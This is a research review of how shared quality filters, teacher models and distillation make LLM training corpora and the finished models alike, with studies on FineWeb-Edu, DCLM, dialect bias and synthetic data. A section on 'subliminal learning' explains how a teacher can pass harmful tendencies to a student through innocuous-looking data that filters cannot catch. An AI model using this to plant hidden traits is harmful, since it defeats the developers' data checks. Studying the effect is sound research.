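The imitation of FineWeb-Edu recovered 84% of the filter's average gain and 73% of its gain on MMLU, compared with 35% and 56% for DCLM. These percentages are imprecise because they are ratios of small differences (the 84% is 2.2 points out of 2.6), but the contrast between the filters is large. Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to come from including more of certain kinds of page, while DCLM's classifier depends more on which pages it picks within each kind.

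Both filters increased the share of politics, health, history, and science and technology. They also increased the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing, and question-and-answer forums. The proportions differed a good deal, and DCLM's filter kept far more entertainment, games, comment sections, and creative writing than the other filter. If two developers each used a different one of these filters, both datasets would shift towards reference material, but by different amounts.

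The last column of the table shows that FineWeb-Edu's filter raised perplexity on held-out text by 2.6, while the imitation raised it by only 0.8. By that measure, the mix of topics and formats accounted for less than a third of the change to the text, although it accounted for most of the benchmark gain. Two corpora with the same mix could therefore contain quite different writing, even if models trained on them had similar scores.

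### Benchmarks as a common target

The Apple team also compared classifiers trained on different reference sets. They used an embedding model to turn each page into a list of 384 numbers and projected the lists onto two dimensions. As the filters became stricter, the selections moved from the crawl towards the common benchmarks, whichever reference set the classifier was trained on.

The agreement is loose, though. Each reference set seemed to favour different tests. Even a classifier trained on a benchmark did not always give its highest scores to the pages closest to that benchmark. Comparing selections on only two of 384 dimensions can also make them look more alike than they are.

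*Quality Classifier Comparison*, a short report from the open-model project Marin, also found no single best reference set. The project trained classifiers on five kinds of good text, including MMLU questions, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and used each classifier to keep the top 20% of one FineWeb snapshot. Wikipedia and the papers did especially well on an internal set of tests. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, did best on a measure of how well models predict evaluation text. In DCLM's mixture, adding more Reddit answers helped more than adding more of OpenHermes, which is weak evidence against the idea that DCLM's filter works mainly because of GPT-4's prose.

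The movement towards benchmarks may come less from the classifiers than from how developers choose them. A developer who tries several reference sets or thresholds keeps whichever gives the best benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues set FineWeb-Edu's cut-off at 3 because it gave the best balance between scores on tests of knowledge and on other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures common sense. They had earlier examined C4's rules because models trained on C4 still beat theirs on HellaSwag, and they adopted most of the rules that closed the gap.

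Wettig and colleagues tuned a corpus to benchmarks without a quality classifier, which helps show whether benchmarks can cause convergence by themselves. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and another 512 on mixtures of formats, then used the results to predict which mixture would suit MMLU and HellaSwag best. The predicted mixture had much in common with those the two filters produce, with more health, history and science, and more tutorials and academic writing. A model trained on randomly chosen pages in these proportions averaged 54.6% on the nine tests, slightly more than the 54.2% for a model trained on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's filter.

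They then imposed this mixture on both filters, so that each filter chose only which pages to keep within each topic and format. The average score rose from 54.2% to 56.2% for FineWeb-Edu's filter and from 55.1% to 56.1% for DCLM's. On HellaSwag, the gap between the two shrank from 3 points to 0.6.

Shared benchmarks therefore look like a separate cause of convergence, at least in topics, formats and scores. This evidence does not extend to individual pages, because neither study tuned two selections separately against the same benchmark and then counted the pages they shared.

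The effect also depends on which benchmarks developers choose. The best mixture for MMLU had much more science and technology, and more academic writing. The best one for HellaSwag had more pages on hobbies, homes and fashion, and many more tutorials. If one developer tuned only for MMLU and another only for HellaSwag, their training data would become less alike. In practice, developers often use the same tests. *Organize the Web* uses the same eight benchmarks as the FineWeb team, but counts the easy and hard parts of ARC separately, which makes nine.

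This makes it harder to measure the effect of shared filters. If two developers both use DCLM's classifier and their corpora have a similar mix of topics, the classifier may be responsible. But both may have chosen it because it raised their scores on the same tests, and another filter chosen that way might have produced a similar mix.

### Encyclopaedic style

A classifier trained on a language model's ratings may also reward a style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested this by having the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. It then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with the two that NVIDIA trained on ratings from Mixtral and Nemotron-340B.

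| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that pass only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA's, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA's, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a cut-off score of 3. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but the detailed results give 6% and list the higher figure under the classifier trained on Mixtral's ratings, so 6% is probably correct for FineWeb-Edu.

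Six per cent is substantial because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If roughly 9 pages in 100 pass as they are, rewriting would let in about 6 more, an increase of two thirds. The comparison is rough because the 9% counts tokens and the 6% counts pages.

Scores rose in each of the 26 subject areas examined, so the effect isn't limited to subjects that already suit an encyclopaedia. Some of the rise may be legitimate, because a clear, well-organised page is easier to learn from and an automatic rewriter can add or remove information despite its instructions. But if the rewriter mostly followed its instructions, the classifiers often gave different scores to the same facts.

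All three classifiers showed this preference, even though their ratings came from three different language models. Changing the rater, as NVIDIA did for legal reasons, evidently doesn't remove it. The cause could be something the raters have in common, or it could be the embedding model, method or set of rated pages that the classifiers share. Finding out would require varying these one at a time. Whatever the cause, the preference could make corpora alike in style even where they share no pages.

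The researchers also had three master's students each score the same 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be much smaller. A constant gap wouldn't change how a filter ranks pages, but it would matter for a fixed cut-off, since a page that the model scores 3 might get only a 2 from a person.

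### Whose language filters remove

A preference for formal prose can also exclude people who write differently. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. An automatic classifier flagged about 0.03% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb, 0.01% in a sample of DCLM and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. By this count, the dialect is around thirty times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered.

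They then ran 16 filters on web pages from RedPajama-V2 that the same classifier had labelled with high confidence as either African American Language or the mainstream English associated with white Americans. The filters included quality classifiers, language detectors and toxicity detectors. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages labelled as African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set doesn't always make a filter more likely to remove these pages.

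The dialect labels are a serious weakness of the filter test. Three native speakers of the dialect checked documents from C4 that the classifier had flagged. Of those labelled with a probability of 0.9 or more, only 23% had any features of the dialect, and many of the others were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The filter test used pages with a probability of at least 0.8. If RedPajama-V2 is similar to C4, most of those pages may not have been in the dialect, and a filter that removed such lists would have been removing junk.

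Deas and colleagues also tested interview transcripts, song lyrics and tweets, where the dialect is much easier to establish. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than the lyrics and tweets. But this test had no transcripts of mainstream speakers for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters penalise the dialect itself.

A simple rule can have a similar effect. C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a list of banned terms. *Data Caricatures* reports that this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as African American Language. Some of these were explicit song lyrics, and the native speakers judged more of the unfiltered text to be offensive or stereotyped. Even so, any developer who reuses the list will probably remove much of the same text, whichever classifier they apply afterwards.

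Penedo and colleagues compared how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted text from different sources. The FineWeb model did better on African American tweets, Reddit and the message board 4chan, while the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Because the FineWeb-Edu model was weaker on informal writing in general, it is hard to tell whether its poorer prediction of the tweets was due to dialect or register.

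Filters may affect other groups too. Wettig and colleagues note that Lucy and colleagues (2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure how filters amplify or suppress different topics, regions and occupations.

### Deduplication and long-lived pages

Deduplication can favour some kinds of page over others. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all of FineWeb's snapshots together, they worked backwards from the newest. A page from an old snapshot survived only if no later snapshot contained it. The poor text left in the 2013 snapshot, about 31 billion tokens, therefore came mostly from pages that had since disappeared or changed. Pages that stay online for years are probably better on average, and deduplicating all snapshots together removes the extra weight they would get from appearing in many of them.

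In models trained on 350 billion tokens, deduplicating across all snapshots brought little improvement over no deduplication, while deduplicating each snapshot separately matched RefinedWeb. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing texts with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few copies of an ordinary page does harm. They also tried several lighter ways to deduplicate across snapshots, but none improved on the separate method.

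Two developers who follow FineWeb's method on Common Crawl will both give extra weight to long-lived pages, even if they use different quality classifiers. Deduplicating across all snapshots, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-CC, avoids this extra weight.

This choice also influenced FineWeb's rules. To design new rules, the team used the 2013 snapshot deduplicated by itself as an example of good text and the fully deduplicated version as an example of bad text. They compared the two versions on more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and found 16 possible rules. They tested these on benchmarks and kept three. GneissWeb, SmolLM2 and OPEN-1B all use text that passed those three rules, so a difference between long-lived and short-lived pages in one old snapshot helped shape several later corpora.

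### Do filters agree only about junk?

The selections made by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu could overlap modestly just because both filters reject the same junk, which would be harmless. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale.

But the filters also remove useful text. Wettig and colleagues applied the classifiers to a crawl that rules and deduplication had already reduced from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average score but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%, and the score on a test of social common sense from 49.9% to 47.9%. Removing only junk should not make a model worse at these tasks. The drops are small and come from single models, but they fit the earlier finding that FineWeb-Edu is weaker than DCLM on common sense.

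The Apple study also compared classifiers with different reference sets. The tenth of the crawl that scored lowest varied a good deal from one classifier to another, while the pages with middling scores varied less. If the classifiers were all detecting the same junk, we would expect them to agree most about the worst pages.

The team also proposed a test of whether one text is cleaner than another. A model trained on the cleaner text should predict the messier text better than a model trained on the messier text does, because the cleaner text is so much easier to learn from. They divided the crawl into bands by the OpenOrca classifier's scores and trained a model on each. Models trained on middle bands predicted the lowest-scoring 30% of pages better than models trained on those pages did, as we would expect if the bottom of the ranking is junk. But models trained on middle bands also predicted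 the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those pages did. The highest-scoring pages were therefore not the cleanest by this test, perhaps because they were less varied.

Classifiers reward some features that are unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier trained on it learned to give short pages higher scores. This preference disappeared when the team trained the classifier against ordinary pages of similar length. Two developers whose reference sets consist of short answers could easily give their classifiers the same preference without noticing.

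Much of the overlap in the pages that filters keep probably comes from rejecting the same junk, but that doesn't explain their shared preferences for reference material and encyclopaedic style. These preferences should matter more as filters become stricter, because a filter that keeps a tenth of a crawl has to choose among decent pages, while one that keeps two thirds can mostly just discard junk.

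Researchers disagree about how strict filters will be for the largest models. Some argue that a large enough model, trained for long enough, does best with no filter at all. If so, well-funded developers could drop their quality classifiers, along with any preferences the classifiers share. But Fang and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that, over a wide range of computing budgets and with suitable changes to training, repeating a strictly filtered corpus up to ten times could beat a single pass over a corpus ten times larger. Developers who act on this result would train their models repeatedly on the same narrow selection of text.

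## What experiments show about data from a shared teacher model

Two developers who use the same teacher model can end up with similar text even if their raw sources had little in common. The degree of similarity probably depends largely on how much material each developer gives the teacher to work from.

When a teacher model rephrases the astronomer's page about tides, the facts should survive, probably in much the same order. If the developer only asks for a lesson on tides, the teacher supplies both the facts and the wording. A teacher can also answer prompts to produce training examples for another model, called the student. The prompts come from elsewhere, but the teacher determines the facts, length, tone and mistakes of the answers.

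### Rewriting two corpora with one model

Mansour and Heckel tested how much of the difference between C4 and FineWeb remains after rephrasing. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 160 million tokens from each corpus with three different prompts. In all three, they told the model to preserve the length and accuracy of the content. In one, they also told it to work sentence by sentence and keep the format and structure. In another, they told it to avoid line breaks, lists and other formatting unless they made the text easier to read. For each prompt, they trained a new classifier on the rewritten text and tested it on other rewritten texts.

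| Instruction to the teacher | Accuracy | Distance is at least | Mean length, C4 | Mean length, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 87.4% | 0.75 | 425 tokens | 621 tokens |
| Keep the format and structure | 83.2% | 0.66 | 436 tokens | 627 tokens |
| Keep only length and content | 79.5% | 0.59 | 408 tokens | 580 tokens |
| Avoid formatting | 66.0% | 0.32 | 371 tokens | 489 tokens |

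Accuracy fell with every prompt, as the data-processing inequality predicts, but the two prompts without formatting instructions lowered it by only 4 and 8 points. A teacher can reword a whole corpus and still keep most of its distinguishing features, such as its subjects, paragraph breaks and text lengths. FineWeb's texts were 46% longer than C4's before rewriting and still 42% longer after the teacher rewrote them without formatting instructions.

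The prompt against formatting lowered accuracy by 21 points. Removing the formatting from the original texts, without using a teacher, lowered it by about 15 points, to 72.4%, so only part of the drop can be due to the teacher's wording. The other six points may reflect GPT-4o-mini's wording, but this split is rough because the prompt allowed some formatting to remain and the model also shortened the texts. Stripping the formatting from the other two sets of rewritten text would have isolated the effect of wording better.

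All three prompts were also rather conservative. Developers who rephrase text for training often ask for a change of form, as NVIDIA did when it turned web pages into questions and answers. The experiment didn't include such a prompt, which would probably remove more of the source than GPT-4o-mini removed here.

### Writing from a topic

When a developer gives a teacher model only a topic, any variety in the text has to come from the list of topics, the prompt and the teacher. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) varied all three in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, write textbook-style passages about them. They trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on this text plus 34 billion tokens of ordinary web text, code and mathematics.

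The diversity score is based on how a language model sorted random texts into groups, ten texts at a time. The model used criteria it had drawn up earlier from other samples, and a further prompt checked whether the groups made sense. The score for each batch is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, and the final score is the average over 5,000 batches. Ten texts that form five pairs score 5/2, or 2.5, while ten texts in two groups of five score 2/5, or 0.4.

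In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics. The larger list generally gave more diverse text. Adding passages per topic increased diversity at first, but then it levelled off or fell, and the accuracy of models trained on the text followed a similar pattern. A teacher model apparently runs out of new things to write about a topic fairly soon. Asking for different styles and kinds of reader made the text more diverse, but letting GPT-4o combine several topics in one passage made it less diverse than giving it one topic at a time.

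Chen and colleagues also compared teachers, using the same prompt for each and only the smaller student model. GPT-4o's text was more diverse than GPT-3.5's, and Llama 3.1 8B's was more diverse than Mistral 7B's. Mixing text from all four raised diversity slightly. It should have raised diversity more if the four had written very different things about their topics, so this is weak evidence that teachers given the same prompt write alike. It is weak because the model that sorts the texts sees ten at a time on unrelated topics, and may barely detect differences between teachers. It may also miss patterns in the teachers' text that are common in its own. The scores did stay consistent when Chen and colleagues changed the sorting model.

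Two corpora can also each be diverse without being independent of each other. If two developers give the same teacher the same topics and the same prompt asking for a hundred styles, both corpora will be very diverse, but they will come from the same distribution.

Having a model continue existing text falls between rephrasing and writing from a topic. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and web text in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Their company, DatologyAI, sells data curation, and the paper introduces its own synthetic data, BeyondWeb. To simulate a data shortage, they cut each paragraph in two and kept only the second half, about 10 billion tokens. A model trained on this text twice averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. A model trained on it once, together with Llama's continuations, averaged 46.2%, the same as a model trained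 on 20 billion tokens of real text.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues point out that Llama may have added knowledge from its own training, which covered far more than 20 billion tokens. If so, two developers who used the same teacher to extend their separate collections would both be adding material from that teacher's training data. But the difference in scores is small, and the experiment didn't measure how much of the new material came from Llama's own knowledge.

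### Changing the teacher

For rephrasing, the choice of teacher doesn't seem to affect the quality of the result a great deal, so developers may not have a strong reason to converge on the best one. Maini, Dorna and colleagues gave four models the same prompt and had each rephrase 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on each set of rewritten text, mixed half and half with ordinary web text.

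| Teacher | Teacher's own benchmark average | Average of the model trained on its text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

Without rephrasing, the score was 45.5%. All four teachers raised it by a similar amount, and the weakest produced the best data. Teacher size mattered somewhat more among smaller models. Data rephrased by Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters gave scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%.

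Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion about teacher size in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. By default, half of the tokens came from FineWeb pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5, and the other half came from rewritten versions of such pages. When Google's Gemma 3 was prompted to turn pages into mathematical word problems, the trained models' average benchmark score was 13.8 with the 270-million-parameter teacher, 15.3 with the 1-billion-parameter teacher and 14.8 with the 27-billion-parameter teacher.

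Developers can therefore rephrase text with almost any competent small model, which gives them less reason to share a teacher. This probably doesn't hold for difficult mathematics or programming, where the teacher has to get the answer right.

The four teachers might write in much the same way, or they might write quite differently and be equally useful to a student. Their similar benchmark scores can't distinguish these possibilities, and Maini, Dorna and colleagues report nothing else about the rewritten text. They argue that diversity is crucial in long training runs, because the gains from BeyondWeb kept growing while those from fixed formats, such as textbooks or questions and answers, levelled off. But they never measured diversity, and they leave developing suitable measures to future work. The source text could also explain part of the difference, since BeyondWeb started from a high-quality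 selection of DCLM, while the question-and-answer data started from the less curated RedPajama.

Niklaus and colleagues measured repetition as well as benchmark scores. They took 10,000 responses to the word-problem prompt from each of six small teachers and counted how many different openings (the first ten characters) appeared. The benchmark scores in the second column are averages over that prompt and three others, which ask for tables, tutorials and FAQs.

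| Teacher family | Average score | Different openings | Outputs with the commonest opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 |

Qwen 3 followed its instructions almost perfectly, and 76% of its outputs began with "Problem:". If two developers each drew one text at random from Qwen 3, the openings would match at least 58% of the time. For SmolLM2, the most common opening alone would produce a match about 10% of the time. The choice of teacher therefore affects how similar two developers' synthetic data will be, even when both use the same prompt. However, sharing the opening "Problem:" does little harm by itself.

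Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than consistency. SmolLM2 gave the best results even though 23% of its word problems contained no digits and only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3. Their measurements give this conclusion only modest support. Falcon 3 came second with few distinct openings, Gemma 3 came fifth with almost as many as SmolLM2, and the overall correlation between consistency of format and benchmark performance was −0.29. Another explanation they offer for SmolLM2's success is that its fine-tuning included rewriting tasks.

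The prompt made a larger difference than the teacher. With Gemma 3 1B as the only teacher, scores ranged from 11.8 to 15.3 across twelve prompts, while the six teachers' averages spanned about two points. Developers publish their prompts and others reuse them, so two developers with different teachers could still give their data the same form by copying the same prompts. Listing the teachers behind each dataset would not reveal that kind of dependence.

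Different teacher models can also add new differences to the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three models, each trained on only one of RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained on the generated text identified the source model 95.6% of the time, while a classifier for text from the three original corpora identified the source corpus 89.8% of the time. They suggest that each model adds distinguishing features to those it picks up from its training data. The result is only a rough guide to what different teachers would do to the same document, because the models also differ in size and amount of training, and they wrote freely instead of rephrasing.

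### How much of the source remains

If a teacher model brought everything it rewrote to its own level of quality, models trained on its output should score about the same regardless of the source text. Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 1B rewrite text from four sources as tutorials. They mixed the tutorials either with original text from the same source or, for all four sources, with high-scoring FineWeb pages.

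| Source | Original text only | Tutorials with the source's original text | Tutorials with high-scoring FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 13.77 | 13.69 | 14.77 |
| FineWeb, scores of 4 or 5 | 11.82 | 14.30 | 14.30 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.33 | 10.36 | 13.88 |
| FineWeb, scores of 0 or 1 | 8.83 | 9.63 | 12.99 |
| Highest minus lowest | 4.94 | 4.67 | 1.78 |

When each training set combined rewritten text with original text from the same source, rewriting hardly narrowed the range of scores. The range became much smaller only when half of every training set was the same FineWeb text. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the quality of the source matters little when the accompanying text is good. For the question of independence, it matters more that much of the similarity in scores may come from the shared text, which was not rewritten.

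These runs can't fully separate the two effects, because they include no mixture of high-scoring FineWeb with each source's unrewritten text. An experiment by Maini, Dorna and colleagues comes closer. They fixed half of the training data as good web text and varied the other half. Without rewriting, the score was 45.6% when the other half was low-quality text and 45.5% when it repeated the good text. With rewriting, the scores were 48.6% for the low-quality text and 49.2% for the good text. Rewriting helped both but didn't bring their scores closer together. The differences are small, and repeating the good text may have lowered its score in the comparison without rewriting.

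The preferences of a quality filter can also persist after a teacher rewrites the text. In the comparison of six teachers, models trained on the rewritten text did worse than a model trained on DCLM on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and PIQA, whichever teacher did the rewriting. On HellaSwag they scored between 7.5 and 7.8, against 9.3 for the DCLM model. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of natural variety in synthetic text. But a model trained on high-scoring FineWeb text that had not been rewritten also scored only 7.5, and one trained on rewritten DCLM text mixed with more DCLM text scored 9.2.

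Most of the weakness therefore seems to come from choosing pages for their educational value. Six teachers from six developers rewrote those pages, and the models trained on the results had nearly the same gap. Rewriting also does some harm, since models trained on Gemma's rewritten text without any web text scored between 6.1 and 7.0. Still, two developers who share an educational-value filter would not avoid its effects by using different teachers.

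### Students trained on a teacher's answers

Developers often fine-tune one model, the student, directly on the answers of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. Mansour and Heckel measured how much closer this brings the student to its teacher. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection. They then gave new prompts from the same collection to GPT-4o, the original Qwen model and the fine-tuned version, and trained a strong classifier to tell the answers apart.

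The classifier distinguished the original Qwen from GPT-4o with 97.4% accuracy. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 79.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of answers removed much of the detectable difference between two models from different companies. The classifier could still identify most of the answers, so the student kept some of its own patterns or did not copy all of the teacher's.

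The test compared one student with one teacher, whereas the claim about shared teachers concerns two students. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two students is at most the sum of their distances from the teacher. If each student's answers were 0.2 from the teacher's, the students could be at most 0.4 apart. But an accuracy of 79.8% means the student's distance from the teacher is still at least 0.6. Two students that far from the teacher could, in principle, have no answers in common, because each might differ from it in its own way.

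Two students trained on the same answers would probably become more alike, since both learn the same phrases and layouts. An experiment with two students from different companies could show how much. It would need prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data, because a student might imitate its teacher on familiar questions but answer others as it did before fine-tuning. Even then, a classifier might rely on features of style, such as headings, that don't show whether the students have learned the same mistakes.

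### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. They called this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it do an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait, and named cats when asked for its favourite animal.

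*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises where the effect has appeared. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in a small Gemma 3 model. The traits in Cloud and colleagues' experiments included a fondness for particular animals and trees, and a tendency to give harmful answers that a teacher had acquired from earlier fine-tuning.

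The effect depends on the models' origins. Cloud and colleagues found that it generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see for a single small training step. Suppose the student still has the base model's parameters *θ*, and the teacher has *θ* + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On some input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately *J*Δ, where *J* contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

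*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The inner product of this change with Δ is *η*‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative. Learning to copy the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student's parameters against the change that produced the trait, and usually moves them partly along it.

The argument applies only if both models start from the same *θ*. In a different base model, the same parameter can have a different function, so Δ no longer describes a change the student could make. The argument also doesn't establish how strongly a particular trait will pass to the student, or whether it will appear in the student's behaviour at all.

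This gives most developers who train their own models from scratch a reason not to worry much about hidden traits in a shared teacher's text. The risk is greater for companies that fine-tune the same open model on answers from another version of it. Their models could acquire the same trait from data that looks harmless, and a filter for suspicious phrases would find nothing to remove.

Even that risk may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, ordinary training of all the parameters would be much less likely to transmit traits this way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the explanation is hard to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

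### Model collapse is a different process

People sometimes discuss shared teachers together with *model collapse*, the decline that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described in models trained on the output of earlier models. In its simplest form, each model trains only on text from the one before. Rare kinds of text may be missing from the sample that the next model trains on, and later models can't recover them. If a subject appears in 1% of documents and the next model trains on only 100, there is a 37% chance that none of them covers it. Real training sets are vastly larger, so the material lost would be much rarer.

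Collapse can happen to one developer working alone, but it takes several generations. A shared teacher affects at least two developers, and can do so in one generation. If the teacher never writes about a subject, none of their corpora will gain text on it from that teacher. Niklaus and colleagues mention collapse when they explain why training only on synthetic text gave lower scores than mixing in web pages. But their experiment involved only one round of rewriting, so it doesn't test what happens when the process repeats.

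The two processes can have opposite effects on independence. Suppose two developers start from the same corpus, and each then trains a series of models on its own previous model's output. Chance partly determines which material drops out, so one developer may lose a rare subject that the other keeps. Each corpus becomes less varied and less like the other, much as small, isolated animal populations lose different genes. If both developers instead drew fresh text from a common teacher in every generation, their corpora would stay similar but would have the same gaps.

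## How alike trained models are, and what that says about their data

Shared filters and teachers matter to users only if finished models give the same answers or make the same mistakes. Models from different companies do both more often than chance predicts, but this could have many causes besides shared data.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied the component-sharing hypothesis, that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs. They were concerned that every employer might reject the same person because they all rely on the same algorithm. A quality classifier or teacher model that several developers use would also count as a shared component.

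### Similar answers to open questions

Good models should agree on facts such as the capital of France, but they have no obvious reason to give the same answer to an open-ended request, such as one for a motto. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They then used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

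The average similarity for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the wording was also identical. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

Random pairs make a weak baseline, because any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from responses the original team gave them. They compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering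 program did. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of same-request pairs did.

Models therefore repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. In addition, the 61% figure is for pairs written by the same model, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models agree.

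*Artificial Hivemind* also compares different models directly. For each request, the team took the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had a distinct way of answering, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the responses gave no clue to which model wrote them. An average of eight therefore suggests that the models' answers overlap, though far from completely.

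In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* asked models for a metaphor about time, and the responses appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the comparisons in 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. In 750 responses from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 81% included a river.

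This agreement is striking, but the models may simply have learned a human habit, as people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They began collecting human metaphors for comparison but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with humans by giving three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from seven developers. In the first test, participants list uses for an object such as a fork. In the second, they write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the third, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, measured as one minus their cosine similarity.

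| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but they were much more similar to one another. Part of the gap in the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distance between answers was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Asking the models for bold and novel answers, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between their full answers from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

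These results are stronger evidence that models are alike than the high scores in *Artificial Hivemind*, because people and models took the same tests. But training data may not be the cause. The 102 people differed in age, job and mood, while every model answered under the same instruction to be a helpful assistant.

If shared data makes models alike, we might expect models from one company to be especially alike. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models with the unrelated models, using a longer list of objects. The average distance was 0.441 among the Llama models and 0.445 among the others. The Llama models presumably share much more training data, yet they were barely more alike. However, with so few models the comparison could easily have missed a real effect, and the unrelated models may also share a lot of data.

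### Where the similarity begins

Pretraining on a large corpus produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. After fine-tuning, most chat models also go through preference training, which rewards answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly. If models became alike mainly in preference training, the filters that developers apply to their corpora would matter much less.

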